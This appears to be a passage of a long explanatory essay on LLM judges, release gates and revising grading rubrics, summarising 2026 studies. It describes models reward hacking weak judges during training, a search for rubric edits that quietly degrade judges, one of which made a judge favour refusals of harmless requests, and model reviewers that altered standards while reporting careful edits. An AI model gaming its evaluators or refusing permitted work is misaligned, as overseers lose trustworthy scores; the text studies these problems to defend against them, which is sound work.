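Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence that a build is good. Suppose half of a company's projects produce good builds, which pass 88% of the time, and half produce bad ones, which pass 10% of the time. If each project gets one attempt, 90% of the builds that pass are good. If each gets up to seven, nearly all the good ones eventually pass, but so do 52% of the bad ones, and only 66% of the builds that pass are good. The judge, the rubric and the threshold are the same in both cases. Seven attempts can happen quickly, as Maiorano's gate ran 38 times in four weeks.

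Real attempts are rarely independent, because successive builds resemble each other and are tested on the same 200 conversations. If scores are normally distributed and any two attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one pass in seven drops to about 35%. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 19%, and at a perfect correlation it is 10%, the same as for a single attempt, because all seven give the same result. But correlation also makes a wrongful release harder to detect, since a build that passed by luck on these conversations will probably pass again if the company repeats the test.

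The chance of passing at least once rises further when engineers read the failed conversations and fix them between attempts, as they normally do. If this adds 5 percentage points to the chance of passing each time, from 10% on the first attempt to 40% on the seventh, the chance of at least one pass in seven attempts is 87%. Some of that increase may be deserved, because a fix for a failed conversation often helps customers in similar situations. The rest comes from fixes that work only on the test set, and nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone.

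Seven attempts amount to weak selection by the measure Gao and colleagues use, log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.1 for seven attempts and about 10 for the 60,000 answers in their largest experiment. Choosing among a handful of builds is therefore more likely to admit mediocre ones by luck than to find one that exploits the judge thoroughly.

### Experiments that train a model to satisfy a judge

Reinforcement learning applies much more pressure. In its rubric-based form, a model answers a prompt several times, a judge scores each answer against a rubric, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model exploits flaws in the judge or the rubric to raise its score. Four preprints from 2026 tracked how answer quality changed as the training judge's score rose.

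In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics but did not influence the training. With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off.

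Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of checks newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The problem also appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak judge's own score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it didn't reveal the decline.

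The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a check, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested for such mistakes by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a check, deleting everything the check required, and having the judge grade them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the check as met.

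Part of the gap between two judges' scores could come from one being stricter, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed difference in strictness couldn't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. In their medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In their science run, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A judge whose errors change as the answers change could also produce this pattern, so they examined the answers too. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists.

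Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of cause in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, because they planted the flaw themselves. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a feature unrelated to quality, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. It did not learn to do so in the other two, possibly because it rarely produced the feature by chance. Exploitation generally began sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers, because training then reinforced the feature and quality together.

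Even with a better judge, a model can still exploit gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model trained with the strong judge against the untrained one on medical questions. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% covered errors or unwanted content. The researchers describe the link between this imbalance and the decline as correlational.

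All four studies used AI models as the reference judges, and several ran each setting only once. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but it could have the same blind spots as the training judges. The divergence still appeared with different reference judges and on different questions.

A team that revises builds by hand applies far less pressure than a training run does. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues went through 12,519 prompts five times, and the algorithm used a score for every answer. The support company submits one build a week and gets about 50 results a year. Training also moves a model in whatever direction raises the score, including directions nobody would think of, whereas engineers mostly try changes they expect to help customers. Hand-revised builds should therefore drift away from the goal more slowly,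 though none of these experiments measured how much more slowly. The difference shrinks if an engineer already knows a weakness of the judge, if the company trains the assistant against the same judge it uses to approve releases, or if software automatically rewrites the assistant's instructions and keeps the version that scores best.

### What an unfinished standard adds

The problems described so far could also occur with a finished standard. The argument that an unfinished standard makes them worse depends on three premises, some better supported than others.

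The first is that a draft has larger gaps. People often notice that a rubric omits something only when they see an output that exploits the omission, and a draft has been used on few outputs. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest why rubrics tend to omit faults: a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but it can hardly list all the ways the answer could mislead. However, they didn't compare drafts with finished rubrics, and a long rubric can have large gaps too. A vague draft might even be harder to exploit in one respect, because it leaves more to the judge's general sense of quality, and only the judges without a rubric noticed the decline.

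A binding gate probably also leads teams to spend effort on the quirks of a draft. If the support company's draft rubric rewards an apology in every reply, engineers with a blocked build will add apologies. When the company later drops that check, the work is wasted, and the apologies may stay in the product because nobody has a reason to remove them. Wang and colleagues show that a planted quirk is usually found under strong pressure, but no experiment has measured how much effort teams lose this way. The loss probably depends on how long a draft stays in force and how much of it survives revision.

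The last premise is that the company may rewrite the standard to fit the builds that passed. People who revise a rubric need examples, and the easiest to find come from the current product. If every recent build opens with an apology, an apology starts to look like part of a normal reply, and the next version of the rubric may require one. Later tests would apply the new rubric, so they couldn't expose the requirement as a quirk of the old draft. Fan and Yoon, who revise rubrics using answers from the model in training, warn that revision "risks drifting toward what the policy already does", where "policy" means that model. They built safeguards against this but did not test what happens without them, so the premise is plausible but not demonstrated. The same concern applies when a model reviews the rubric that will grade its own outputs.

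A gap in the draft standard can let a flawed build through, and that build can then shape the next draft. This loop requires that the gate put pressure on engineers to pass and that people revise the standard by looking at what passed. An advisory gate weakens the loop because engineers can explain a failing result instead of designing around it.

Pressure also has a benefit, because the company can find gaps by looking at the builds that exploit them. Fan and Yoon use the model's answers this way to find loosely worded checks. But this works only if somebody reads the builds that pass as well as the ones that fail, and a binding gate gives people little reason to read the passing ones.

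### Does the pressure stop at the threshold?

Most of this evidence concerns maximising a score, whereas a gate requires only 90%. A team whose build scores 93% has no reason to push further, so on this view the pressure ends before it can do much harm.

The experiments give this some support. In the runs with a weak judge, quality improved before it declined, so a team that stopped early would have kept most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that a common safeguard, a penalty on moving too far from the original model, worked much like stopping early. A gate also selects weakly when most builds pass it. Maiorano's gate passed 36 of 38, far from the strict selection that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn about.

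But a threshold relieves pressure only on builds that have already reached it. A build at 88% is still under full pressure, and small gains there are easy to get by luck or by pleasing the judge. Thomas and Uminsky describe a case from the English health service in the 2000s, which Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood had studied. Hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to move staff there, some kept patients waiting outside in ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Gaming may not explain the whole difference, since patients may misremember. Still, hospitals distorted care to meet these targets, even though they only had to reach a threshold.

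Bevan and Hood call the crowding of results around a target a threshold effect. They also describe a ratchet effect, known from Soviet production targets. A factory director who far exceeded the plan could expect a higher target the next year, so sensible directors exceeded it only slightly. A team that expects its threshold to rise with its scores has the same reason to hold back improvements.

An uncalibrated judge can also make the threshold too high to meet reliably through good work alone. With the judge that passes only 89% of good conversations, the support company would average below the 90% threshold even if every conversation were good. Its engineers could reach 90% reliably only by learning what this judge tends to pass.

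The objection is therefore strongest when good builds pass the threshold by a wide margin and the team expects the threshold not to change. Both conditions are less likely while the standard is being revised.

### Does changing the criteria prevent gaming?

Another objection is that revising a standard should make it harder to game, because engineers can't tailor a build to a rubric they can't predict. Two of the 2026 preprints appear to support this.

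In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues removed a random share of each rubric's checks from the reward at every training step, so an answer that relied on a trick to pass one check earned credit only when that check was in use. In the science run with their largest model, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, 18.0 points with about 30% of the checks dropped, and 16.4 points with about half dropped. Averaged over the last third of training, the score was 7 points higher with half the checks dropped than with the full rubric. On medical questions, the gain was 2 points.

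The method softened the decline but did not stop it. In the medical run, dropping 60% of the checks gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining checks no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the checks on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric alone.

Near-duplicate checks weaken the protection that comes from dropping checks at random. If three checks express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Otherwise at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same trick. Grouping similar checks and dropping each group together improved the results further.

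Yang and colleagues varied only the sample of checks that counted at each training step. The full rubric stayed the same, and they used complete rubrics for every evaluation. At the support company's gate, the nearest equivalent would be to draw 200 conversations at random from a pool of several thousand for every build. Engineers could no longer tailor replies to particular conversations, and the definition of a good reply would stay the same. The drawback is that fresh conversations make repeated attempts more independent, which moves a bad build's chance of passing within seven attempts back towards 52%. A company that varies its test conversations therefore has more reason to limit or count the attempts.

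*MetaRubric* goes further by rewriting the checks during training. After each stage, a model proposes clearer wording for checks that the current answers have shown to be ambiguous. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. In a run on HealthBench questions, the method revised 45% of the checks. On a test of biomedical questions with known answers, three small models trained this way scored 6 to 20 points higher than with a fixed judge and rubric. That gain can't be attributed to rewording alone, because the method also included stricter rules for giving credit. When Fan and Yoon froze both the wording and the weights of the checks, one model lost 3.2 points on a medical conversation benchmark and a related model lost 4.4 points on a dental X-ray benchmark, with a single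 training run for each setting.

Fan and Yoon accepted a new wording of the rubric only if it brought the judge closer to a reference panel on answers set aside for this purpose, and if a separate review confirmed that the original requirement was unchanged. The rubric became more precise, but its aim stayed the same. The tests that measured the improvement weren't part of the revision, so nobody could raise the final score by rewriting them.

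Both methods therefore support varying or clarifying the questions while the aim stays fixed, but not changing the aim itself. If the support company drops its policy check because no build can pass it, or adds a check that the current build already meets, the next pass rate will rise without any gain in quality by the old standard. Whether a revision favours the current build matters more than whether it comes as a surprise. A surprise revision may expose a build tailored to the old rubric, but the tailoring will be rewarded if the revision is modelled on that build.

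The company can tell the two kinds of change apart by having its expert relabel some old conversations under the new rubric. If the labels stay the same, only the questions or their wording have changed, and scores from before and after the revision still refer to the same goal. If the labels change, the goal has changed too. Changing the goal may be right, as when the company shortens its refund window, but it doesn't protect against gaming, and an old pass is no longer evidence that a build meets the new standard.

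## How the written criteria change, and what each revision does to verdicts

Relabelling old conversations can show whether a revision changed the goal, but only if the expert's idea of a good reply has stayed the same. That idea often shifts, because grading outputs changes what people want from them.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this effect criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then drafts several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks.

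Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They worked mostly with 100 tweets, from which GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract up to three well-known names, excluding hashtags, and describe each in a sentence. Seven participants chose criteria before grading anything. The other two graded five to ten outputs first and found this very useful because it revealed rules they couldn't have taken from the instructions. One of the seven said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

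As they graded, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria for faults they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first required every extracted name to be a proper noun and failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most names be proper nouns.

One participant wanted the model to ignore hashtags completely, so that "#Nike" in a tweet would not produce "Nike" in the output. Another accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the # character and matched only the second participant's grades. The first had worked out what the hashtag rule meant only after grading several outputs.

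The grades were not always reliable either. One participant twice failed an output that they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A company that calibrated its judge on labels like these would be using a criterion that its expert had already given up.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. They need criteria to grade, but they discover some of those criteria by grading. Some criteria depend on what a particular model produces, since few people would think of writing a rule about copied hashtags before seeing an output that contained one. A new model or a reworded prompt produces different outputs, so the criteria may change again.

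The researchers doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had graded for longer. They compare the situation to courts, where new cases keep raising questions about what a law means. They couldn't test this in their study because the sessions were short, few participants went through more than one round, and none put their checks into use. The argument is convincing for new kinds of output, but it gives less reason to expect continued drift when a product's outputs stay much the same from month to month.

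People's grades can also change without any change in their criteria. In the preprint *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement). The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale of 0 to 10, which could have been chance. The researchers hardly changed how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. So an expert who reverses an old label may simply be inconsistent, and a team should look for a reason before rewriting the rubric to match.

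Zhang and colleagues also used the first round of ratings to tune a system that selects research ideas. The system's later selections seemed better at first, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers corrected for the change in how the same people rated the repeated idea.

One response to criteria drift is to discover criteria automatically. *RubricCraft* (2026), which describes EvalGen as its closest precedent, derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task. This removes the need to grade outputs first, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

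### Four kinds of revision

Similar-looking changes to a rubric can have very different effects, so it helps to separate revisions that clarify, correct or extend the standard from those that replace it.

- **Clarifying** settles how to read a check without changing what the expert accepts. Writing "a name may appear without its # symbol" would do this for the participant who accepted "Nike".
- **Correcting** brings the text into line with labels that the expert still stands by. If the support company's refund check fails accurate replies because they paraphrase the policy, rewording the check corrects it.
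- **Extending** adds a requirement that somebody has decided on, such as an offer to follow up. Some replies that used to be good are now bad, and the company knows why.
- **Replacing** changes which outputs are acceptable although nobody has decided that this should happen. The person or model making the edit usually believes that it is a clarification.

The change from "all" to "most" in the proper-noun rule is hard to classify. It is a correction if the participants never meant "all" strictly, but a replacement if they lowered their requirements to what the model could manage, as with the earlier rubric that came to require apologies. Asking them whether they would accept the same exceptions from a better model would help to distinguish the two cases.

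### How much the content of a rubric matters

The cloud-security experiment from the first section measured how much verdicts change when only the rubric is revised. Asgari and colleagues described 12 imaginary cloud systems, each with two planted security problems, and prepared correct and faulty reports on them. Each faulty report had one fault, such as a missed problem or an invented one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a system's description, one report and a rubric. It answered each check in the rubric with yes or no, and the report passed only if every answer was yes.

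When the judge used six checks per system that a researcher wrote by hand, 96% of the correct reports passed. Only 4% passed with twelve checks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the same descriptions, and 2% passed with the eight most important of those twelve. Every faulty report failed under both the six-check and the full twelve-check rubrics. When the judge had no checks and was only asked whether the report was correct, it passed every correct report, but also every report that had missed a problem.

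The generated checks did more harm than the handwritten ones because they required things outside the task, such as a mention of missing resource locks, which protect an account from accidental deletion. The number of checks was not the reason, since going from two handwritten checks to six raised the share of faulty reports caught from 52% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 96%.

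In this experiment, writing the same checks as a paragraph or having the judge score each one from 1 to 5 changed the pass rate for correct reports by at most about four percentage points. Replacing Sonnet with Claude Haiku or Claude Opus had a similarly small effect. The judges differed widely only when they had no specific checks and instead rated reports on three general qualities, and a pass required top marks on all three. Haiku then passed 13% of correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

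The choice of judge can still matter. All three judges here came from one company, whereas the essay audit had models from four providers score on a scale and found large differences in severity. Judges also differ in how closely they follow the text, as the reversed criteria in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* showed. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work by Amin and colleagues in which safety judges remained sensitive to a rubric's phrasing. The safer conclusion is that the content of the checks can outweigh everything else when a judge follows them.

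Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on two public datasets with human labels. One of them, RAGTruth, contains answers and summaries that a model had to base on a given source. Without a checklist, the judge passed 81% of the responses that human annotators had labeled faithful and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks for faithfulness, it passed 41% of the faithful responses and caught 95% of the unfaithful ones.

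One question in that dataset was why the software company Oracle had two chief executives. One response was that the founder had stepped down and two people had taken over, which the source supported. The annotators accepted it, but the judge failed it under a check against inferences beyond the source. Many answers need a small inference of this kind, so the check conflicted with the task. In the same comparison on SummEdits, a dataset of conversation summaries, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 91% to 77%. The effect was smaller because the general checks rarely required anything that a good summary lacked.

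### Why ten reasonable checks can fail good work

Under all-must-pass grading, one wrong "no" fails an output. Suppose each check in a rubric wrongly fails 5% of good outputs, and these mistakes are independent. A good output then passes ten checks with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the rubric fails about 40% of good work. No single check looks bad, since each is right about 95% of the good outputs.

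The share of good outputs that pass every check depends on how far the checks' mistakes overlap. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, 95% still pass when the checks all fail the same outputs, but only half pass when each check fails a different 5%. In the cloud-security experiment, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall rate to within two points, so independence was a good approximation there.

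For the support company, this limits how often each check can be wrong. If every conversation is good, each of four independent checks can wrongly fail at most 2.6% of conversations if the average pass rate is to stay at 90%. With ten checks, the limit is about 1%. Adding a check therefore fails more good conversations unless the checks become more accurate, even when the new requirement is sensible.

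A company can reject fewer correct reports by changing the rule that combines the checks. Asgari and colleagues tried this with another rubric that Opus had written, which averaged about eight checks per system. After three rounds of rewording, the rubric passed 5.6% of correct reports. When they allowed one "no" per report, it passed 69%.

Allowing one "no" also lets through any fault that only one check catches. In one of the imaginary systems, the handwritten rubric caught five of six faulty reports, but four of those five had failed only one check. With one "no" allowed, it would have caught one of the six. The more lenient rule suits a rubric with overlapping checks better than one where each check covers a different fault.

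A common way of testing a rubric can hide its excessive strictness. Teams often build a validation set by planting faults, so most of its items are bad. Accuracy on such a set mainly rewards failing things, and a rubric that fails everything is 90% accurate if 90% of the items are bad. The generated rubric that passed 5.6% of correct reports caught 98.6% of faulty ones. Its accuracy on two different mixtures would be

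- 90% faulty: 0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6% = 89%
- 50% faulty: 0.5 × 98.6% + 0.5 × 5.6% = 52%

On the same larger set of reports, the handwritten rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of faulty ones. It would score 85% on the first mixture, lower than a rubric that is useless for releasing anything. Reporting the two rates separately avoids this misleading ranking.

### What happens when a model reviews the rubric

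Asgari and colleagues tested whether a model could improve draft rubrics by looking for gaps and ambiguities. In each of four rounds, a Claude model reviewed the rubrics for all 12 systems without seeing any labelled reports, and rewrote them so that a judge reading them literally would reach the right verdict.

One of the two starting rubrics was the handwritten one. The other was the generated draft, which Opus had revised once after seeing 36 reports labelled pass or fail. That revision raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to between 81% and 83%. The revised rubric no longer required reports to recommend fixes, and it added an open question about whether the report mentions every other real weakness in the system.

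To test this, the researchers added a real weakness to each system that no one who wrote or reviewed the rubrics had seen. A previously correct report now left something out. The labelled rubric caught all 12 omissions, and the handwritten one caught none.

| Starting rubric | Measure | Before review | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Correct reports passed | 97% | 6% and 11% (Opus, two runs), 6% (Haiku), 64% (Sonnet) |
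| Revised from labels | Unexpected omissions caught | 100% | 25% and 8% (Opus, two runs), 67% (Haiku), 25% (Sonnet) |

When the reviewers started from the handwritten rubric, they mostly added requirements for advice on fixing problems. After four rounds of revision for the storage system, three of the nine checks each failed every correct report. These checks required a recommended fix, a remark about logging on a second account, and a mention of at least one minor protection gap. Opus's notes describe the revisions in terms that sound like careful editing: merging redundant checks, adding a ranking by severity, and clarifying what counts as the main fix.

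The rubric revised from labels went wrong in the opposite direction. Opus deleted the coverage question in nearly every system, calling it "the vague completeness check" in one note. Sonnet replaced it with a list of the items it expected, so the question could no longer catch anything else. In several systems, Haiku wrote into the check that no further weakness existed and that the judge should normally answer yes. The question had to be open-ended to catch something unforeseen, but that openness looked like a fault to a reviewer.

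These revisions replaced the standard, although the reviewer was told only to make it clearer and more complete. That instruction may have contributed, since a reviewer told to find gaps is likely to find some. Keeping the number of checks the same did not prevent the damage, but in this experiment allowing the reviewer only to delete or merge checks did, and the rubrics also became shorter.

Having a model write its own tests doesn't expose the problem either. In another attempt to repair the generated draft, a model wrote test reports with expected verdicts and revised the rubric whenever a judge's verdict differed. The judge matched the expected verdict on at least 71 of 72 tests in every round, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. The model had included advice on fixes in the test reports it labeled as passing, so the tests contained the same mistake as the rubric.

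The datasets with human labels gave similar results. On RAGTruth, revising the rubric with 48 labelled responses raised the share of faithful responses passed from 43% to 71%, and one round of self-review lowered it to 46%. On SummEdits, one round lowered the share of consistent summaries passed from 78% to 55%. The reviewer's note said it had tightened clauses "a literal judge could exploit", but those clauses were there because human annotators had accepted the kind of summary they allowed. When the reviewer was limited to deleting and merging, the share still fell, to 71%, because some merged checks became longer, though a drop of that size could be chance.

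This is a preprint, and Claude models did all of its judging, rubric writing and reviewing. Models from other companies might add different or fewer requirements. The samples were small, with 36 correct reports and 12 unexpected omissions, although a fall from 97% to 6% is far too large to be chance. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, so it doesn't show that a colleague asked to look for gaps would do better.

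### Finding the checks that matter

Before deleting a check, a team needs to know which outputs would pass without it. The number of outputs each check fails doesn't show this, because several checks may fail the same output. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the contributors one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average difference it makes.

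Under all-must-pass grading, an output fails as soon as the rubric includes one check that returns "no". If k checks return "no" and checks are added to the rubric in random order, each of the k is equally likely to be added first and cause the failure. Each therefore gets 1/k of the credit if the output was bad, or 1/k of the blame if it was good, and the other checks get nothing.

The study illustrates this with four checks, A to D, and five outputs:

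| Output | True label | Checks answering "no" | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Bad | A | A gets 1 credit |
| R2 | Bad | A, B | A and B get ½ credit each |
| R3 | Bad | B, C, D | B, C and D get ⅓ credit each |
| R4 | Good | D | D gets 1 blame |
| R5 | Good | None | None |

A has 1.5 credits, B has 0.83, and C and D have 0.33 each, which add up to the three bad outputs caught. Only D has any blame. Deleting A would let R1 pass, because no other check catches it. The researchers call this a unique catch. Deleting B alone or C alone changes no verdict. Deleting D lets the good output R4 pass without letting any of the bad outputs among these five through, since B and C still catch R3.

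Either B or C can be deleted safely, but deleting both leaves only D to catch R3, so the team has to recalculate after every deletion. A check with no credit may still be useful, because the labelled outputs may not include the fault it guards against. For example, a check against promising illegal refunds would have no credit in a sample where the assistant never promised one.

Applied to the reviewed rubrics, the method shows that 78 of the 186 checks the models deleted across all the cloud-security runs had a unique catch, and only two had any blame. The models deleted many useful checks, and they kept or added the ones that failed good reports.

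### Four rules for approving a revision

Asgari and colleagues then tested four rules for deciding which edits to accept, the way programmers approve changes to code. They applied the rules to ten series of model revisions, using labelled reports where a rule required them.

| Rule | What it accepts | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| R (regression test) | The whole revision, if results on a labelled set barely get worse and no unexpected omission gets through | It accepted a revision that changed no verdict on the labelled set but cut correct reports passed elsewhere from 96% to 71% |
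| P (provenance) | Edits that leave alone all checks from people or labels, plus new checks that fail no more than half of all reports | New checks that each failed a minority of reports got through, and correct reports passed fell to 83% in one series |
| S (Shapley) | Deletions that lose no unique catch, and additions or rewrites that fail no more good reports and lose no unique catch | It allowed deletion of the coverage question, and unexpected omissions caught fell to between 25% and 50% |
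| S+P | Only edits that satisfy both S and P | In one series, a rewritten check entered as a new one, and correct reports passed fell from 75% to 58% |

In nine of the ten series, Rule R worked by rejecting every revision, which restored the original rubric. But it can only detect damage on the kinds of output in its labelled set. The one revision it accepted came from Sonnet and caused damage on the eight systems that the set didn't cover.

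When a revision arrives, Rule P needs a record of where each check came from but no labels. It kept the coverage question in every series. But its screen for new checks is coarse. Several checks that each fail a modest share of good reports can together fail many, as the all-must-pass calculation shows.

Rule S failed because it had too few examples. Each system had only one report with an unexpected omission, and the researchers hid a report's own label when scoring it to keep the test fair. With that label hidden, there was no evidence that the coverage question caught anything special, so Rule S dropped the question. A company could use the labels it had collected, but it would have the same problem with faults it hadn't labelled yet. The researchers recommend at least two labelled examples of every rare fault.

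Combining S and P gave the best result, with nine of the ten series staying within five points of where they started. A program identified rewrites by comparing the wording of old and new checks. In the tenth series, Sonnet's new version of the coverage question differed so much from the old one that the program counted it as an addition. The new version wrongly failed one correct report per system, and this again went undetected when that report's label was hidden. When Haiku and Opus graded two of the series in place of Sonnet, the combined rule still kept the rubrics close to their starting quality.

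On RAGTruth, the combined rule kept the pass rate for faithful responses at 71%, whereas unrestricted review had lowered it to 48%. On SummEdits, the rule recovered only about half of the loss. It froze only checks it identified as coming from labels, but much of what had been learned from the labels was in individual clauses of checks that otherwise matched the generated draft.

All four rules protect the old standard, including its mistakes. If a person wrote a bad check, rule P preserves it. If the support company deliberately shortens its refund window, rule R counts the new verdicts as damage because they contradict the old labels. The company would first have to relabel the affected conversations, then judge the revised text against the new labels. Relabeling also forces somebody to decide openly that the standard is changing, which a replacement does not require.

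### Edits that pass validation and do harm elsewhere

Rule R's weakness may be hard to fix by choosing a better validation set. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that pick the better of two answers. They looked for rubric edits that kept a judge's accuracy on one dataset while lowering it on another, and they call the result rubric-induced preference drift.

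In the worst case, the judge's agreement with human choices about harmlessness rose from 69% to 71% on the validation data but fell from 83% to 55% on the other dataset, not much better than guessing. For helpfulness, the largest fall was 9.5 points. The edited rubrics also lowered accuracy in most cases when other judge models used them, so the problem was largely in their wording.

Reading the edited rubrics would not have revealed the problem. In blind comparisons, human readers and two language models tended to prefer them to the originals. The edits changed the relative weight of criteria that were each reasonable. For example, one rubric gave more weight to brevity, and the judge began to prefer answers too short to be useful. Another treated not engaging as the safest choice, so the judge favoured refusals even for harmless requests. Models trained on the judge's choices then learned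 the same preferences.

These large falls came from a deliberate search for harmful edits, with some access to the data where the harm would appear. Ordinary revision should do less damage. When Ding and colleagues optimised rubrics only for the validation data, the same judge's accuracy on the other datasets changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. An honest team should expect changes closer to these, though a fall of almost five points could still determine whether a release passes.

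The usual precautions helped only partly. A majority vote of three judges reduced the 9.5-point fall to 5.8, and requiring good results on a second validation dataset reduced it to 4.3. In the worst harmlessness case, the second dataset did not reduce the 28-point fall at all. A support company that validates a new rubric on questions about orders therefore learns little about how the rubric performs on refund complaints, and needs labelled examples of both.

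### Freezing the text

A team could keep careless edits from moving the standard by forbidding edits while the rubric is in use. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Rulers that does this. A model first turns a human rubric into a fixed package of checks, descriptions of each score level and rules about what evidence the judge must cite. The system then computes a hash of the package, a short code that changes if even one character of the package changes. The judge uses the same package for every output, and a final step adjusts its scores to the human scale using up to 200 human-scored examples.

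Rulers mainly addresses the problem of a judge interpreting the same rubric differently from one output to the next. Its method agreed with human scores better than four other methods in most tests, which covered essays, summaries and short texts written from data. That agreement stayed fairly stable when the researchers reordered or reworded the original rubric.

Freezing contributed only part of this. When Hong and colleagues removed the fixed package and had the judge interpret the raw rubric each time, agreement fell on all four datasets, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell from 0.71 to 0.68 on essays and from 0.61 to 0.55 on texts written from data. The scores without the package had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

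A hash proves that the text is unchanged but doesn't check whether it is right. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague or incomplete rubric may stay that way when frozen. Having a model write the package adds another risk, since the models in the cloud-security study added their own requirements when they wrote or revised rubrics. Hong and colleagues did check that their packages kept the intended structure of the original rubrics.

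Freezing the rubric also doesn't stop criteria drift. As the support company's expert reads more conversations, she may change her mind about what a good reply is. The company must then either enforce a rubric its own expert no longer agrees with or issue a new version with a new hash. The hash at least prevents the standard from changing unnoticed between builds, and the company can record the rubric version with every result.

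## What happens when the grading model is replaced

The hash in Rulers can show that a rubric's text has not changed, but it does not cover the grading model, which can change while the rubric stays the same.

### Why judges change under an unchanged rubric

A team may replace its judge because a newer model is cheaper or more accurate, or the provider may make the change. Developers can often request a model by an alias, a short name that the provider redirects to a new version when one appears. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases moved to the newest version, typically within a week of its release, and recommended exact version names for products in use. Anthropic has since changed its naming, and from the 4.6 generation on, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refers to one version whose weights and configuration the company does not update, though claude-sonnet-4-5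 is still an alias.

An exact version name protects a gate only until the provider retires the model. In November 2026, OpenAI's retirement list gave shutdown dates of 11 December for GPT-5 and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 mini, the judge that Lee and colleagues found accurate enough on AlpacaEval. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but according to the list, it gave notice for GPT-4.1 mini on 14 October. That leaves a team using it as a judge only three months to choose and calibrate a replacement.

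A judge also changes when somebody edits its prompt. OpenAI is closing its prompt storage service and evaluation tools on 30 November 2026, so teams that use them have to move their prompts into their own code and their graders into another tool. Anyone who tidies up a prompt during the move changes the judge, even if the model stays the same.

### Three ways in which a new judge can differ

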